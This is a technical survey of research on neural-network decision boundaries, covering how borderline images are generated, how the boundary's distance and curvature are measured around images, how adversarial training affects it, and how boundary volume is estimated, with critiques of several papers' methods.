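Walker saw this effect in a measure of the boundary's shape called boundary divergence. To calculate it, one picks random borderline points, draws vectors between them, and takes the cosine of the angle between pairs of vectors. On a straight boundary, every cosine is 1 or −1, while a more complicated boundary gives more cosines near 0. The measure is 1 minus the average cosine, so a higher value should mean more complexity. The signs have to be ignored, or the 1s and −1s from a straight boundary would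 cancel out. The values matched the visible complexity of the boundaries when the points were well spread, but made the boundaries seem straighter than they were when the points were bunched. EDC2 stayed around 0.5 in both cases, as one would expect from points so close to the boundary.

Boundary divergence works in two dimensions, where a flat boundary is a line, but it wouldn't carry over directly to images. Two random directions within a flat 783-dimensional boundary between MNIST digits are nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, so a perfectly flat boundary would have a divergence of about 0.97. The DBC score has the same flaw.

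Walker's experiments show that points can bunch without any sign of it in the measures, though they don't show that this happened in the 2019 paper. A comparison of two networks would therefore also need a check that their borderline images are equally varied, especially if the architectures differ, since the same α1 and α2 might work well for one and cause bunching for the other.

### Newer ways to generate borderline images

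Later methods mostly replace the autoencoders with generative models, which can produce more realistic images. The use of generative models to locate a boundary predates DeepDIG. In *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, Huijser and van Gemert used a generative model to create a row of examples along a line and asked a person to mark where the class changed. These marks show where the person places the boundary, and a classifier then learns from them.

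GASTeN trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and steers the generator towards images near a given classifier's boundary. Teixeira and colleagues describe a version with a loss term that lets the user set how far from the boundary the images may be. This limit is a setting of the generator, whereas DeepDIG applies its limit in a separate search at the end.

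Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, present a program called Mimicry, which avoids overlays by mixing images inside the generator. It uses StyleGAN, a type of GAN that builds each picture from a stack of vectors. In one common version, the first three vectors mainly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the rest control colour. Mimicry generates an image of one class and checks which class the tested network considers second most likely. It then generates an image of that second class and blends the two stacks level by level:

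new vector = κ·(vector from the first image) + (1 − κ)·(vector from the second image),

with a separate κ at each level. An optimiser adjusts these values to bring the image closer to the boundary. Mixing a blue car with a white truck can therefore give the car some of the truck's shape while preserving its colour, where a pixel average would show both vehicles at once.

Weißl and colleagues tested Mimicry on five datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. Mimicry found images closer to the boundary than two earlier programs did, and human assessors judged more of its images to be valid. It needs no access to the network beyond its outputs, but it does need a StyleGAN trained on the same kind of data. Using this generator makes the images more realistic but limits the search to parts of the boundary where the generator can produce images.

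Borderline images also have uses beyond studying the boundary. Many methods for explaining a network's decision compare the input with a neutral baseline image. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* argues that this baseline should lie on the decision boundary, because a neutral image should favour no class. In *Decision Boundary-aware Generation for Long-tailed Learning*, Yang (2026) generates images that take the boundary into account to help with training sets in which some classes are rare. In the most unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 used to test such methods, the largest class can have 5,000 images and the smallest only 50.

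### Whether people find the images ambiguous

An image can be borderline for a network and perfectly clear to a person. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tested this on a large scale. They generated handwritten digits with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, and steered it with one of two losses. The first asks one classifier to give two digits equal probability. For a 3 and a 7, it is

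−½ log p_3 − ½ log p_7,

which is lowest when both probabilities are 1/2. The minimum is therefore a true borderline point, with no third digit in contention. The second loss asks one classifier to be confident that the image is a 3 and another to be confident that it is a 7. An image that satisfies it lies between the two classifiers' boundaries and may be well away from each of them.

Of the 400 people who labelled the images, 246 passed the attention checks, leaving 116,715 answers for 19,943 images. Wei and colleagues count an image as a success if at least 80 per cent of the answers name either of the two intended digits and each digit gets at least 10 per cent. They call an image biased if nearly everyone picks the same intended digit. Successes and biased images together made up close to 80 per cent of the total, so most images looked like at least one of the intended digits.

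The threshold for ambiguity was low, however. Each image had about six answers on average, so a single dissenting answer was usually enough to put the second digit above 10 per cent. Wei and colleagues also report that people disagreed to some extent on more than half of the images, but this too could mean one person out of six. Some of the dissenting answers may have been slips.

For a VGG classifier trained only on ordinary MNIST digits, the rank correlation between the network's uncertainty and the people's was 0.08. The images on which the network was most undecided were hardly more confusing to people than the others. The set consisted largely of images chosen to be difficult for classifiers, which may have lowered the correlation. Wei and colleagues then trained the network further on the people's answers. This moved its boundary and raised the correlation to 0.74, making its borderline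 images a good guide to what people find ambiguous.

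## Measuring the boundary in fifty directions around an image

In November 2026, Paiton and colleagues measured how the boundary runs around each image by searching from it in up to 50 directions, all at right angles to one another. Bisection between two images finds only one crossing, so it doesn't show, for example, whether the boundary comes close to either image on one side or on many.

### The search

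The first search looks for the shortest change to the image that alters its label, as a minimum-norm attack does. The second looks for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, the third for the shortest at right angles to both, and so on. To find the next change δ for an image x, the program minimises

1/L(x + δ) + κ·‖δ‖

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability of the correct class. The result has to meet three conditions:

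- At x + δ, some other class has a higher score than the correct one.
- Every pixel value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.
- δ is perpendicular to all the changes found so far.

The first term shrinks as the probability of the correct class falls, and the second keeps the change short. A binary search sets κ, the weight of the second term.

The 50 changes span a 50-dimensional space around the image. Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions in this space and located the boundary along each one by bisection. The 50 original crossings alone could not show whether the boundary stays close to the image between those directions or comes close only in narrow spikes along them.

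The experiment used two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, on CIFAR-10, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers. Each classifier had a normally trained version and an adversarially trained one, which had learned from images altered by changes of length 0.5. The sample was 100 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class.

### Why a second crossing is informative

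Suppose the boundary near an image is a single flat surface at distance D. A line from the image at an angle θ to the surface's normal reaches the surface after a distance of D/cos θ. This distance is shortest along the normal, and a line at right angles to the normal never meets the surface because it runs parallel to it. If the second search finds a crossing close to the image, either the boundary bends or the crossing is on the border with another class.

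The diamond |x1| + |x2| = 1 has such a bend. One of the boundary points nearest its centre is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.707 away. The point (0.5, −0.5), at right angles to the first, is equally close because the boundary folds at the corner (1, 0), which lies halfway between the two directions and is 1.41 times as far away. Paiton and colleagues calculate a similar ratio for each image by dividing the largest distance among the random directions by the largest distance along the perpendicular ones.

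This reasoning assumes that the first search found the normal exactly. If it was slightly off, later directions could reach the same flat surface at a slant. But the squared cosines of the angles between the normal and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so the distances d1, d2, … to a flat boundary must satisfy

(D/d1)² + (D/d2)² + … ≤ 1.

If the boundary were flat, fifty crossings at the same distance d would therefore put it at most d/√50 from the image, about a seventh of d. The first search would then have missed a much closer crossing.

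### How close the boundary was

Paiton and colleagues report the networks' accuracy after moving every image a fixed distance along its first direction, its second, and so on up to the tenth.

| Length of the change | Normal, 1st direction | Normal, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
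| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

Each percentage is the accuracy on unaltered images multiplied by the share of the 100 sampled images that kept their label. For the normal network at a length of 0.25, 1.91 per cent means that 2 images kept their label along the first direction, and 10.48 per cent means that 11 did along the tenth. Even in the tenth direction, the boundary was within 0.25 of the other 89 images. For the adversarially trained network, it was within 0.25 of 12 images in the first direction and none in the tenth.

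A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers, alters each by only 0.0045, or about one of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. Paiton and colleagues found that the changes became visible at around the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network and only beyond the fiftieth for the normal one.

The figures also make a single flat boundary unlikely. At least 43 of the images were more than 0.1 from the normal network's boundary in the first direction and less than 0.25 in the tenth. By the inequality above, a flat boundary would fit these distances only if the first search had overshot the true distance by at least 56 per cent. Paiton and colleagues report that their first distances agree with those from earlier attacks, so errors this large on so many images would be surprising.

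In directions between the perpendicular ones, the distance to the boundary usually varied little and grew smoothly as the space gained dimensions, but in a few cases it was much larger. These measurements exclude every random direction in which the crossing lay outside the valid range of pixel values, leaving at least 40 per cent of the directions for the normal network and at least 60 per cent for the adversarially trained one. The exclusion probably makes the boundary seem closer than it is, because a larger change is more likely to push some pixel out of range.

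The distances to the boundary were almost the same for the two normally trained networks, although they differ in architecture and accuracy. The distances were larger for the adversarially trained WideResNet than for the adversarially trained ResNet, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between either of them and the normally trained networks.

From images of any one class, the search reached several other classes, so some of the close crossings belong to different borders. Paiton and colleagues measured this variety with entropy, which is 0 if every crossing leads to the same class. For the normal ResNet, it ranged from 1.01 for cars to 1.79 for trucks. They also measured the boundary's curvature to find out how much it bends.

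### Measuring curvature

The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius. To measure a surface's curvature at a point, one cuts the surface with a plane that contains the normal and some direction v along the surface. The cut is a curve, and the circle that fits it best at that point gives the curvature in the direction v. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, give a formula for a boundary F = 0 and a direction v of length 1:

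curvature = (v·Hv) / (length of the gradient of F)

where H is the Hessian, the table of F's second derivatives. For the ellipse x1² + 2x2² = 1, H has the entries 2 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At the point (1, 0), the gradient is (2, 0) and v is (0, 1), so the curvature is 4/2 = 2. At the flatter top of the ellipse, (0, 0.707), it is 2/2.83, or 0.71.

A surface in many dimensions can bend differently in each direction. The shape operator is a linear map that takes a small step along the surface and returns how the normal turns, up to a sign. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions, and its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. A CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, and their average is the mean curvature.

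Paiton and colleagues count curvature as positive where the boundary bends towards the image, as a sphere around it would, and negative where it bends away. Positive curvature has a limit at the boundary point nearest to the image, because if the boundary curled towards the image with a radius smaller than the distance between them, it would come closer to the image somewhere else.

None of this works directly on a ReLU network, because its boundary is flat within each piece and creased between pieces, so the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The formula would give a curvature of 0 at nearly every point, even if the boundary folded sharply nearby. Paiton and colleagues therefore used networks with ELU units, which are smoother and which Wetzel also chose. They call ELUs twice differentiable, although the second derivative jumps at 0. Replacing ReLUs with ELUs had little effect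 on accuracy, with or without an attack. It could still affect the boundary's curvature, and *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the curvature of the units themselves influences how robust a network is.

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) instead compares the gradients at two points a distance h apart. This detects the creases of a ReLU network, but the result depends on h. For example, suppose a step starts at (0.9, 0.1), on the diamond's upper right side, and heads towards the corner (1, 0). With h = 0.1, the step stays on the same side and the estimated curvature is 0. With h = 0.2, it passes the corner and the estimate is 5. With h = 1, the estimate is 1.

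Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong. They test two of them on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. The test doesn't show that the formula Ben Poole and colleagues used in 2016 is wrong. That formula restricts the Hessian to the directions along the surface and divides by the length of the gradient, a step that also appears in Paiton and colleagues' own derivation. In n dimensions it returns n numbers instead of n − 1, and the extra number is a 0 for the normal direction. Counting that 0 as an error of 1/r and averaging over all n numbers gives 1/(n·r). This exactly matches the reported errors, which for r = 0.1 are 5 in two dimensions, 2 in five and 1 in ten.

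The other formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, was off by as much as 150,000. As printed, it omits a division by the squared length of the gradient, so it is correct only when the gradient has length 1. Fawzi and colleagues' 2018 paper gives the same expression but describes it as a projection onto the surface and uses only the nonzero eigenvalues. If their program did what the description suggests, their measurements are sound.

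### Which way the boundary bends

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature in ten directions for each of 50 images. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The boundary was more curved between an image and its adversarial examples than between two test images, and more curved within the space of adversarial directions than within random spaces. The normal network's boundary tended to have negative mean curvature near images. A smaller test on the WideResNet, with ten images and eight directions, gave similar results.

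These results agree with what Fawzi and colleagues found earlier in two smaller CIFAR-10 networks. At the boundary points nearest to 1,000 images, most principal curvatures were close to zero. A few directions were strongly curved, and more of these had negative curvature than positive.

The strongly curved directions were also largely the same across images. Fawzi and colleagues collected them from 100 training images and kept the 200 most common. An adversarial change had 60 to 64 per cent of its length within the space these directions span, compared with 25 per cent for random noise and about 10 per cent for the difference between two images. Noise within this space changed far more labels than noise at right angles to it.

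Negative curvature means that the other class's region bulges towards the image. An experiment by He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, supports this picture. They took adversarial examples just past the boundary, made 100 copies of each with random noise added, and took the network's most common answer. With a flat boundary, slightly more than half of the copies should keep the wrong label. Instead, the most common answer was the correct label for 95 per cent of the examples on MNIST and 71 per cent on CIFAR-10. A bulge would explain this, because most random steps from a point near its tip lead out of it.

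Even slight curvature can have this effect because it adds up over thousands of directions. Random noise of length s moves a point almost entirely along the boundary, which bends away over that distance by about s²/2 times the magnitude of the mean curvature.

*Persistent Classification* (2024) measures how much random noise an input can take before fewer than 70 per cent of its noisy copies keep their label, and finds that adversarial examples tolerate much less than natural images. The paper presents this as strong evidence that adversarial examples lie inside cones or highly curved parts of the wrong class's region. But a point just past a flat boundary would also fall below 70 per cent with little noise, since nearly half of its noisy copies would cross back. He and colleagues' votes are better evidence, because a flat boundary would not produce them.

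If the boundary bends away from the image at most crossings, a single smooth shell around the image can't explain why there are so many. Several bulges, or borders with several classes, would fit better. But curvature at a point doesn't show what the boundary does farther away, so the measurements leave both possibilities open.

### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training flattened the boundary in Paiton and colleagues' networks, both near adversarial examples and between test images. The flattening was strongest in the adversarial directions and weaker in random ones.

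Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already seen flatter boundaries in pictures of two-dimensional slices, but they measured the curvature of the loss, and a loss can be curved even where the boundary is flat. After they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples, the loss was much closer to linear around test images, so a one-step attack worked almost as well as a 20-step attack. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 38.0 per cent under the one-step attack and 0.2 per cent under the 20-step attack before fine-tuning, and 61.0 and 56.9 per cent afterwards.

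They also give a reason why a curved loss makes a network easier to attack. Suppose the loss at an image is c below the level at which the label changes. Along a line, let g be the slope of the loss and ν its curvature. The distance to the boundary is then

(g/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With g = c = 1, this distance is 0.73 for ν = 1 and 0.5 for ν = 4, and it approaches 1 as ν goes to zero. The label changes sooner when the loss steepens more along the way.

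To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the curvature of the loss and without adversarial examples. Under an attack that changed each pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels, accuracy was 0.0 per cent for a normally trained ResNet-18, 36.3 per cent for the penalised network and 43.7 per cent for an adversarially trained one. Low curvature therefore accounts for much of the benefit of adversarial training, but not all of it.

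The greater distance to the boundary fits Mickisch and colleagues' finding that, on MNIST, the average distance after adversarial training was nearly twice that after normal training. They also found that misclassified images lie much closer to the boundary than others, and that their distance shrinks during training, even adversarial training. They suggest that the loss penalises these mistakes and so pulls the boundary towards those images. Paiton and colleagues' sample has no misclassified images, so it probably leaves out the images closest to the boundary.

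In random directions, the effect of adversarial training is less consistent. When He and colleagues searched along 1,000 random perpendicular directions from CIFAR-10 images and 784 from MNIST digits, they found that adversarial training moved the boundary farther away on CIFAR-10 but closer on MNIST. Their method could not have found the close crossings that Paiton and colleagues describe. On CIFAR-10 it checked the label in steps of length 0.43, and a flat boundary at distance D is typically about 55·D away in a random direction, because the images have 3,072 dimensions and √3,072 is about 55. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard derived bounds for the intermediate case, an attack confined to a random subspace. These bounds depend on the boundary's curvature. In a subspace spanned by 50 random directions, the nearest crossing of a flat boundary would be about 8·D away.

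Paiton and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training increases the variety of classes near an image. In the ResNet, the entropy rose for eight of the ten classes (from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer) but fell for birds and ships. In the WideResNet, it rose for only six classes, and the average entropy went from 1.59 to 1.66. The changes that reach an adversarially trained network's boundary are also several times longer, and longer changes may simply reach more classes.

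In theory, adversarial training should move the boundary only a limited distance. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) compares the classifier that makes the fewest errors with the best classifier under attacks of size ε. With enough data, the distance between their boundaries is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε if the first boundary is smooth enough. This limit applies to an ideal learner, and only where the data are not too sparse. A network's boundary can move much more if normal training put it in the wrong place.

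### Pockets or large regions

Paiton and colleagues present their results as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated, which they attribute to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). That paper suggested that adversarial examples form low-probability "pockets", but it also called the set of them "dense (much like the rational numbers)", meaning there is one close to virtually every test image. According to a 2018 survey, *Adversarial Examples*, later researchers came to believe that adversarial examples fill large, high-dimensional regions. The word "dense" has caused some confusion because Paiton and colleagues use it for these large regions, while Szegedy and colleagues used it for points that are everywhere but have no volume.

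A neural network's scores change continuously, so if a wrong class clearly has the highest score at one point, it also has the highest score throughout a small ball around that point. The comparison with rational numbers therefore can't be literally right, because every rational number has irrational numbers arbitrarily close to it. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) makes a different objection, that nobody had explained why training would produce such pockets.

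The dispute is therefore about how large the regions are and whether they connect. Fawzi and colleagues tested whether they connect in CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They took 1,000 pairs, each made up of a real image and an adversarial example that the network gave the same label, and searched for a path between them that kept that label throughout. They appear to have found one for every pair, and the paths were on average only about 0.01 per cent longer than a straight line. They checked the label only at closely spaced points, so a path could still cross a very thin region of another class. But the adversarial examples seem to belong to the same region as ordinary images of the class they are mistaken for.

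Paiton and colleagues' measurements in 50 directions rule out adversarial regions that are just a few thin spikes, because the boundary stays close to the image in many perpendicular directions and in most of the directions between them. Regions that extend in so many directions can still have a very low probability. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions has only about 13 per cent of its length in any given 50-dimensional space, so random noise has little chance of reaching them. This evidence contradicts the "isolated" reading of Szegedy and colleagues, but not their claim that random sampling would almost never find adversarial examples.

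An unlikely region can also be close to almost every image. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains this with data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, where even a small set of errors is close to most points. Bell-shaped data with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions behave similarly. A flat boundary that cuts off 1 per cent of such data is 2.3 from the centre, while a typical point is 55 from the centre. According to the book, this alone probably does not explain adversarial examples for real images, which are not spread evenly and may lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions.

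Other work suggests that only a limited number of directions are important. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) calculates a small set of directions from a network's weights. Removing these directions from adversarial changes cut the attack's success rate from 28.01 to 9.20 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42 per cent. The paper also cites an early estimate that adversarial changes to MNIST digits occupy a few tens of dimensions.

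Paiton and colleagues criticise how earlier studies counted such dimensions. To keep pixel values valid, these studies clipped any value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, which can change a direction. For example, if the first of two pixels is already 0, clipping turns the change (−0.1, 0.1) into (0, 0.1), and its angle with (0.1, 0.1) drops from 90 to 45 degrees. Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure of two earlier studies, one of them He and colleagues', on 100 MNIST digits and found that no pair of directions was still perpendicular after clipping.

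### MNIST and the role of the data

Paiton and colleagues' figures show a large difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10, although they describe the two sets of results as largely consistent. At a length of 2, the normal MNIST network's accuracy was 1.77 per cent along the first direction, 47.91 per cent along the third and 83.54 per cent along the fifth. At a length of 0.25, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was only 10.48 per cent even along the tenth. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95 per cent of the MNIST digits, but 50 for every CIFAR-10 image.

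This is partly because most pixels in an MNIST digit are close to 0 or 1 and can change in only one direction. In a six-dimensional space around a digit, the normal network's boundary was outside the valid range 90 per cent of the time.

The data may matter even more. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues argued that a network's boundary is close only along features that help separate the classes. They first trained a network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which differed between the two classes. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that dimension. At right angles to it, the distance was 12.4 in the direction where the boundary was closest and 102 in three random directions.

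For real images, the researchers measured the distance to the boundary separately for coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine ones (high frequencies). On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close for coarse patterns and far for fine ones. On CIFAR-10, it was about equally close for both. To check that this came from the data, they swapped the coarse and fine patterns in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the distances largely swapped too. When they removed the fine patterns from the CIFAR-10 training images, the boundary moved far away in those directions, and accuracy on the original test images fell by only about 3 percentage points.

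CIFAR-10 images are therefore likely to have close crossings in unusually many directions, which makes the dataset a poor basis for conclusions about images in general. The MNIST figures also support this conclusion.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found that adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary most for fine patterns, although the adversarial changes used in training contained hardly any fine patterns. Shifting training images slightly in some directions can therefore move the boundary in other directions. Fine-tuning a network with adversarial changes to just 100 training images pushed the boundary away from those images, with much less effect around other images.

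### Fifty directions out of 3,072

The 50 directions cover 1.6 per cent of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Paiton and colleagues stopped at 50 because of the computing time. The search had succeeded for every image up to that point, so the total number of close directions is unknown.

The search is also greedy, meaning it never revises an earlier direction. Suppose the boundary is 1.0 away in two perpendicular directions and 0.9 away halfway between them. The search takes the halfway direction first, and the boundary may be very far away in the only remaining direction in that plane. In that case, the search records one close crossing instead of two. Each individual search can also miss a shorter change. Both errors make the region of close crossings look smaller than it is, so they don't undermine the finding that the region is large.

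Larger images could give different results. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds, across a range of image sizes and architectures, that adversarial examples become easier to construct as input dimensions increase. It leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, so 50 directions would cover only 0.03 per cent of them.

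## Estimating the size of the boundary with random points and attacks

Searching from an image in fifty directions shows how close the boundary is to that image, but not how much boundary there is overall. In March 2026, Burfitt and colleagues estimated the boundary's total size without locating it, by testing what share of random inputs lie very close to it. They call this size boundary volume, which is a length in the plane, an area in three dimensions and the equivalent of an area in higher dimensions. It differs from the number of pieces in the boundary, since cutting a flat side into ten pieces doesn't change its area.

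### From a tube to an area

The points within a small distance ε of a surface form a tube around it. The tube covers both sides of the surface, so its volume is about 2ε times the surface's area. Hermann Weyl worked out the exact volume for smooth surfaces in 1939. The first term of his formula is proportional to the area, and the later terms depend on curvature and become negligible as ε shrinks.

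The diamond |x1| + |x2| = 1 has a perimeter of 4√2, or 5.66. With ε = 0.01, its tube has an area of about 0.02 × 5.66 = 0.113. In a square of side 3 around the diamond, which has an area of 9, the tube takes up 1.26 per cent. If one draws 10,000 random points from the square, about 126 should land in the tube. Working backwards from 126 hits gives a perimeter of

(126 / 10,000) × 9 / 0.02 = 5.67.

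The number of hits varies by chance, typically by about its square root. Here that is 11 hits, or 9 per cent of the total hits. With 100,000 points, the error falls to about 3 per cent.

This error depends on the number of hits, not the number of dimensions, so random sampling avoids the exponential growth that rules out a grid.

If ε is too small, few points land in the tube and the sampling error grows, but if it is too large, the area term no longer dominates. Burfitt and colleagues used 100,000 points per measurement and values of ε from 0.0003 to 0.003, all smaller than the step between adjacent levels in an ordinary 256-level image file. They also calculate that the estimated share has only about a 2-in-a-billion chance of being off by 0.01 or more. This is a weak guarantee for the diamond, because its whole share is only 0.0126, so an error of 0.01 would be almost as large.

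### The fast gradient sign attack

For the diamond, one can calculate whether a point is in the tube. For a large network, Burfitt and colleagues attack the point and count it as a hit if a change of at most ε alters the label. They use the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It changes an input x in a single step to

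x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

The sign function turns every positive entry of the gradient into 1 and every negative entry into −1. Each pixel therefore moves by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. Random points have no correct label, so the loss must use the label the network gives them.

At (0.52, 0.47), just inside the diamond, F is −0.01. Both entries of the gradient are positive, so an attack with ε = 0.01 moves the point to (0.53, 0.48). F is now 0.01 and the label has changed, so the point is a hit. From (0.5, 0.45), the same attack only raises F from −0.05 to −0.03, so the label stays the same and the point is a miss.

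The attack works because many small changes add up. If a linear classifier has 784 weights of size 0.01, moving every pixel by 0.25 in the right direction changes its score by 0.25 × 0.01 × 784 = 1.96. If each pixel moves in a random direction instead, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by only 0.07. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent.

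For a two-class linear classifier, the attack does at least as much damage as any other change of the same size, so the test for being in the tube is exact. For other networks, the test is approximate. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the attack was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest possible change.

### A tube of uneven width

The attack limits the largest change to any pixel, but Weyl's formula uses Euclidean distance, so the tube is wider wherever the boundary is at a slant to the axes. Moving both coordinates by 0.01 covers a distance of 0.0141 along the diamond's normal, so the tube is √2 times as wide as before and contains about 1.8 per cent of the random points instead of 1.26. The tube around a square with the same perimeter and sides parallel to the axes would still contain 1.26 per cent.

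In n dimensions, the tube is between 1 and √n times as wide as the Euclidean one. It is narrowest where the network's score depends on a single pixel, and widest where it depends equally on all of them. Burfitt and colleagues argue that for a randomly oriented flat boundary, this factor is nearly constant, so it doesn't affect comparisons between networks.

The theorem puts the average factor close to √(2/π), or 0.80. This is impossible because a change is always at least as long as its largest entry, so the factor must be at least 1. The proof treats the point (1, …, 1)/√n as if its largest entry were 1. Correcting this multiplies the factor by √n, to about 22 for MNIST and 44 for CIFAR-10. The factor is still nearly constant, varying by less than 3 per cent for MNIST, so the main argument holds for random orientations.

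However, a trained network's boundary does not have a random orientation. Burfitt and colleagues cite Fawzi and colleagues' finding that the boundary near images is flat in most directions. A flat boundary can still depend on a few pixels or on all of them. If dropout makes a network use more pixels, the measured volume of its boundary goes up even if the boundary's area stays the same.

### Three places to look

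Burfitt and colleagues draw their random points from three regions:

- **All inputs.** Each pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1.
- **Near the training data.** Each point comes from a small cube centred on a training image, in which every pixel can differ from the image by up to δ. In most experiments, δ was 0.2.
- **Near the boundary between classes.** The cubes are centred on points near the boundary instead. To find these points, the program bisects the line between two training images of different classes ten times.

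Almost all points in the first region look like static, and the network's labels for static have little to do with its task. Burfitt and colleagues left this measurement out of their main results because it was too noisy.

The other two regions are also less local than they seem, because distances concentrate in high dimensions. The squared distance between two points is a sum with one term per dimension. When there are many independent terms, the large and small ones balance out and the total is nearly the same for every pair. Two random points in a unit square are 0.52 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In a unit cube with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, the average grows to 11.4 but the standard deviation is 0.24.

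Real images behave this way to a lesser extent. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the difference between the largest and smallest distances between two images is 10.056 times the smallest, so the farthest pair is about 11 times as far apart as the closest. Burfitt and colleagues call 10.056 small compared with the largest possible distance, 55.4, but 10.056 is a ratio and can't be compared directly with a distance.

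With δ = 0.2, nearly all random points in a cube around an MNIST digit are between 3.1 and 3.4 away from the digit, so the second measurement samples digits covered in noise and almost never points close to the original digits.

### What the volumes respond to

These distances affect how to interpret the volumes. Suppose the boundary near a digit is flat and depends about equally on all pixels. The random points are more than 3 away from the digit, but they are spread over so many directions that they are typically only 0.12 closer to or farther from the boundary than the digit is. With ε = 0.003, the value for fully connected MNIST networks, 44 per cent of the points would be hits if the boundary passed through the digit, 11 per cent if it were 0.2 away and about 0.01 per cent if it were 0.5 away. The volume near the training data may therefore depend more on how many training images are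 very close to the boundary than on how complicated the boundary is.

On MNIST, the volume near the training data grew more than proportionally with ε, which Burfitt and colleagues attribute to curvature. By the same calculation, a flat boundary could also explain this growth. If the boundary were 0.4 away, doubling ε from 0.0015 to 0.003 would nearly triple the number of hits.

The volume between classes can fall when the boundary becomes more curved. If a flat boundary passes through the centre of an MNIST cube, about 15 per cent of the points are hits at ε = 0.001. If the boundary curves like a sphere of radius 50, it bends away from where most of the points are, and the share drops to about 10 per cent. A higher volume could therefore mean a flatter boundary, although many folds would also raise it.

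### The dropout experiments

Burfitt and colleagues investigated whether networks with smaller decision boundaries are more accurate on new images. They varied dropout, which switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. They set this share between 0 and 0.5 in the last hidden layer and trained ten networks at each setting. The networks were small, with either one to three hidden layers of 100 or 1,024 units, or two or three convolutional layers.

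| Data | Network | Training | Dropout with the best accuracy | Volume near training data, as dropout rises | Volume between classes, as dropout rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional | SGD | 0.5, the highest tested | falls throughout | rises |
| MNIST | convolutional | Adam | about 0.4 | lowest at 0.3 | mostly rises |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | Adam | 0.3 to 0.4 | lowest around 0.3 | rises slightly |
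| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | Adam | levels off from 0.3 | lowest at 0.2 to 0.3 | rises slightly |
| MNIST | fully connected | SGD | about 0.1 | lowest at 0.1 to 0.15 | falls |
| MNIST | fully connected | Adam | about 0.1 | lowest at 0.1 to 0.15 | rises |
| Fashion-MNIST | fully connected | Adam | where the volume between classes peaks | falls throughout | rises, then falls |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | Adam | peaks near 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35 | rises and falls repeatedly | dips near the same three values |

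In the convolutional networks, the boundary volume near the training data was lowest at or just below the dropout rate with the best accuracy. It sometimes started to rise again before accuracy reached its peak, and the volume between classes rose with accuracy over most of the range. Burfitt and colleagues' description of boundary volume as "inversely proportional to classification accuracy" is therefore too strong.

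The fully connected networks show no consistent pattern. The best accuracy coincided with a low volume near the training data on MNIST, a high volume between classes on Fashion-MNIST, and low volumes between classes on CIFAR-10. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that the best networks often occur at a turning point of one of the two volumes. This claim is hard to disprove because a peak or a dip in either volume would fit it, and noisy curves have many of both.

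### What a failed attack means

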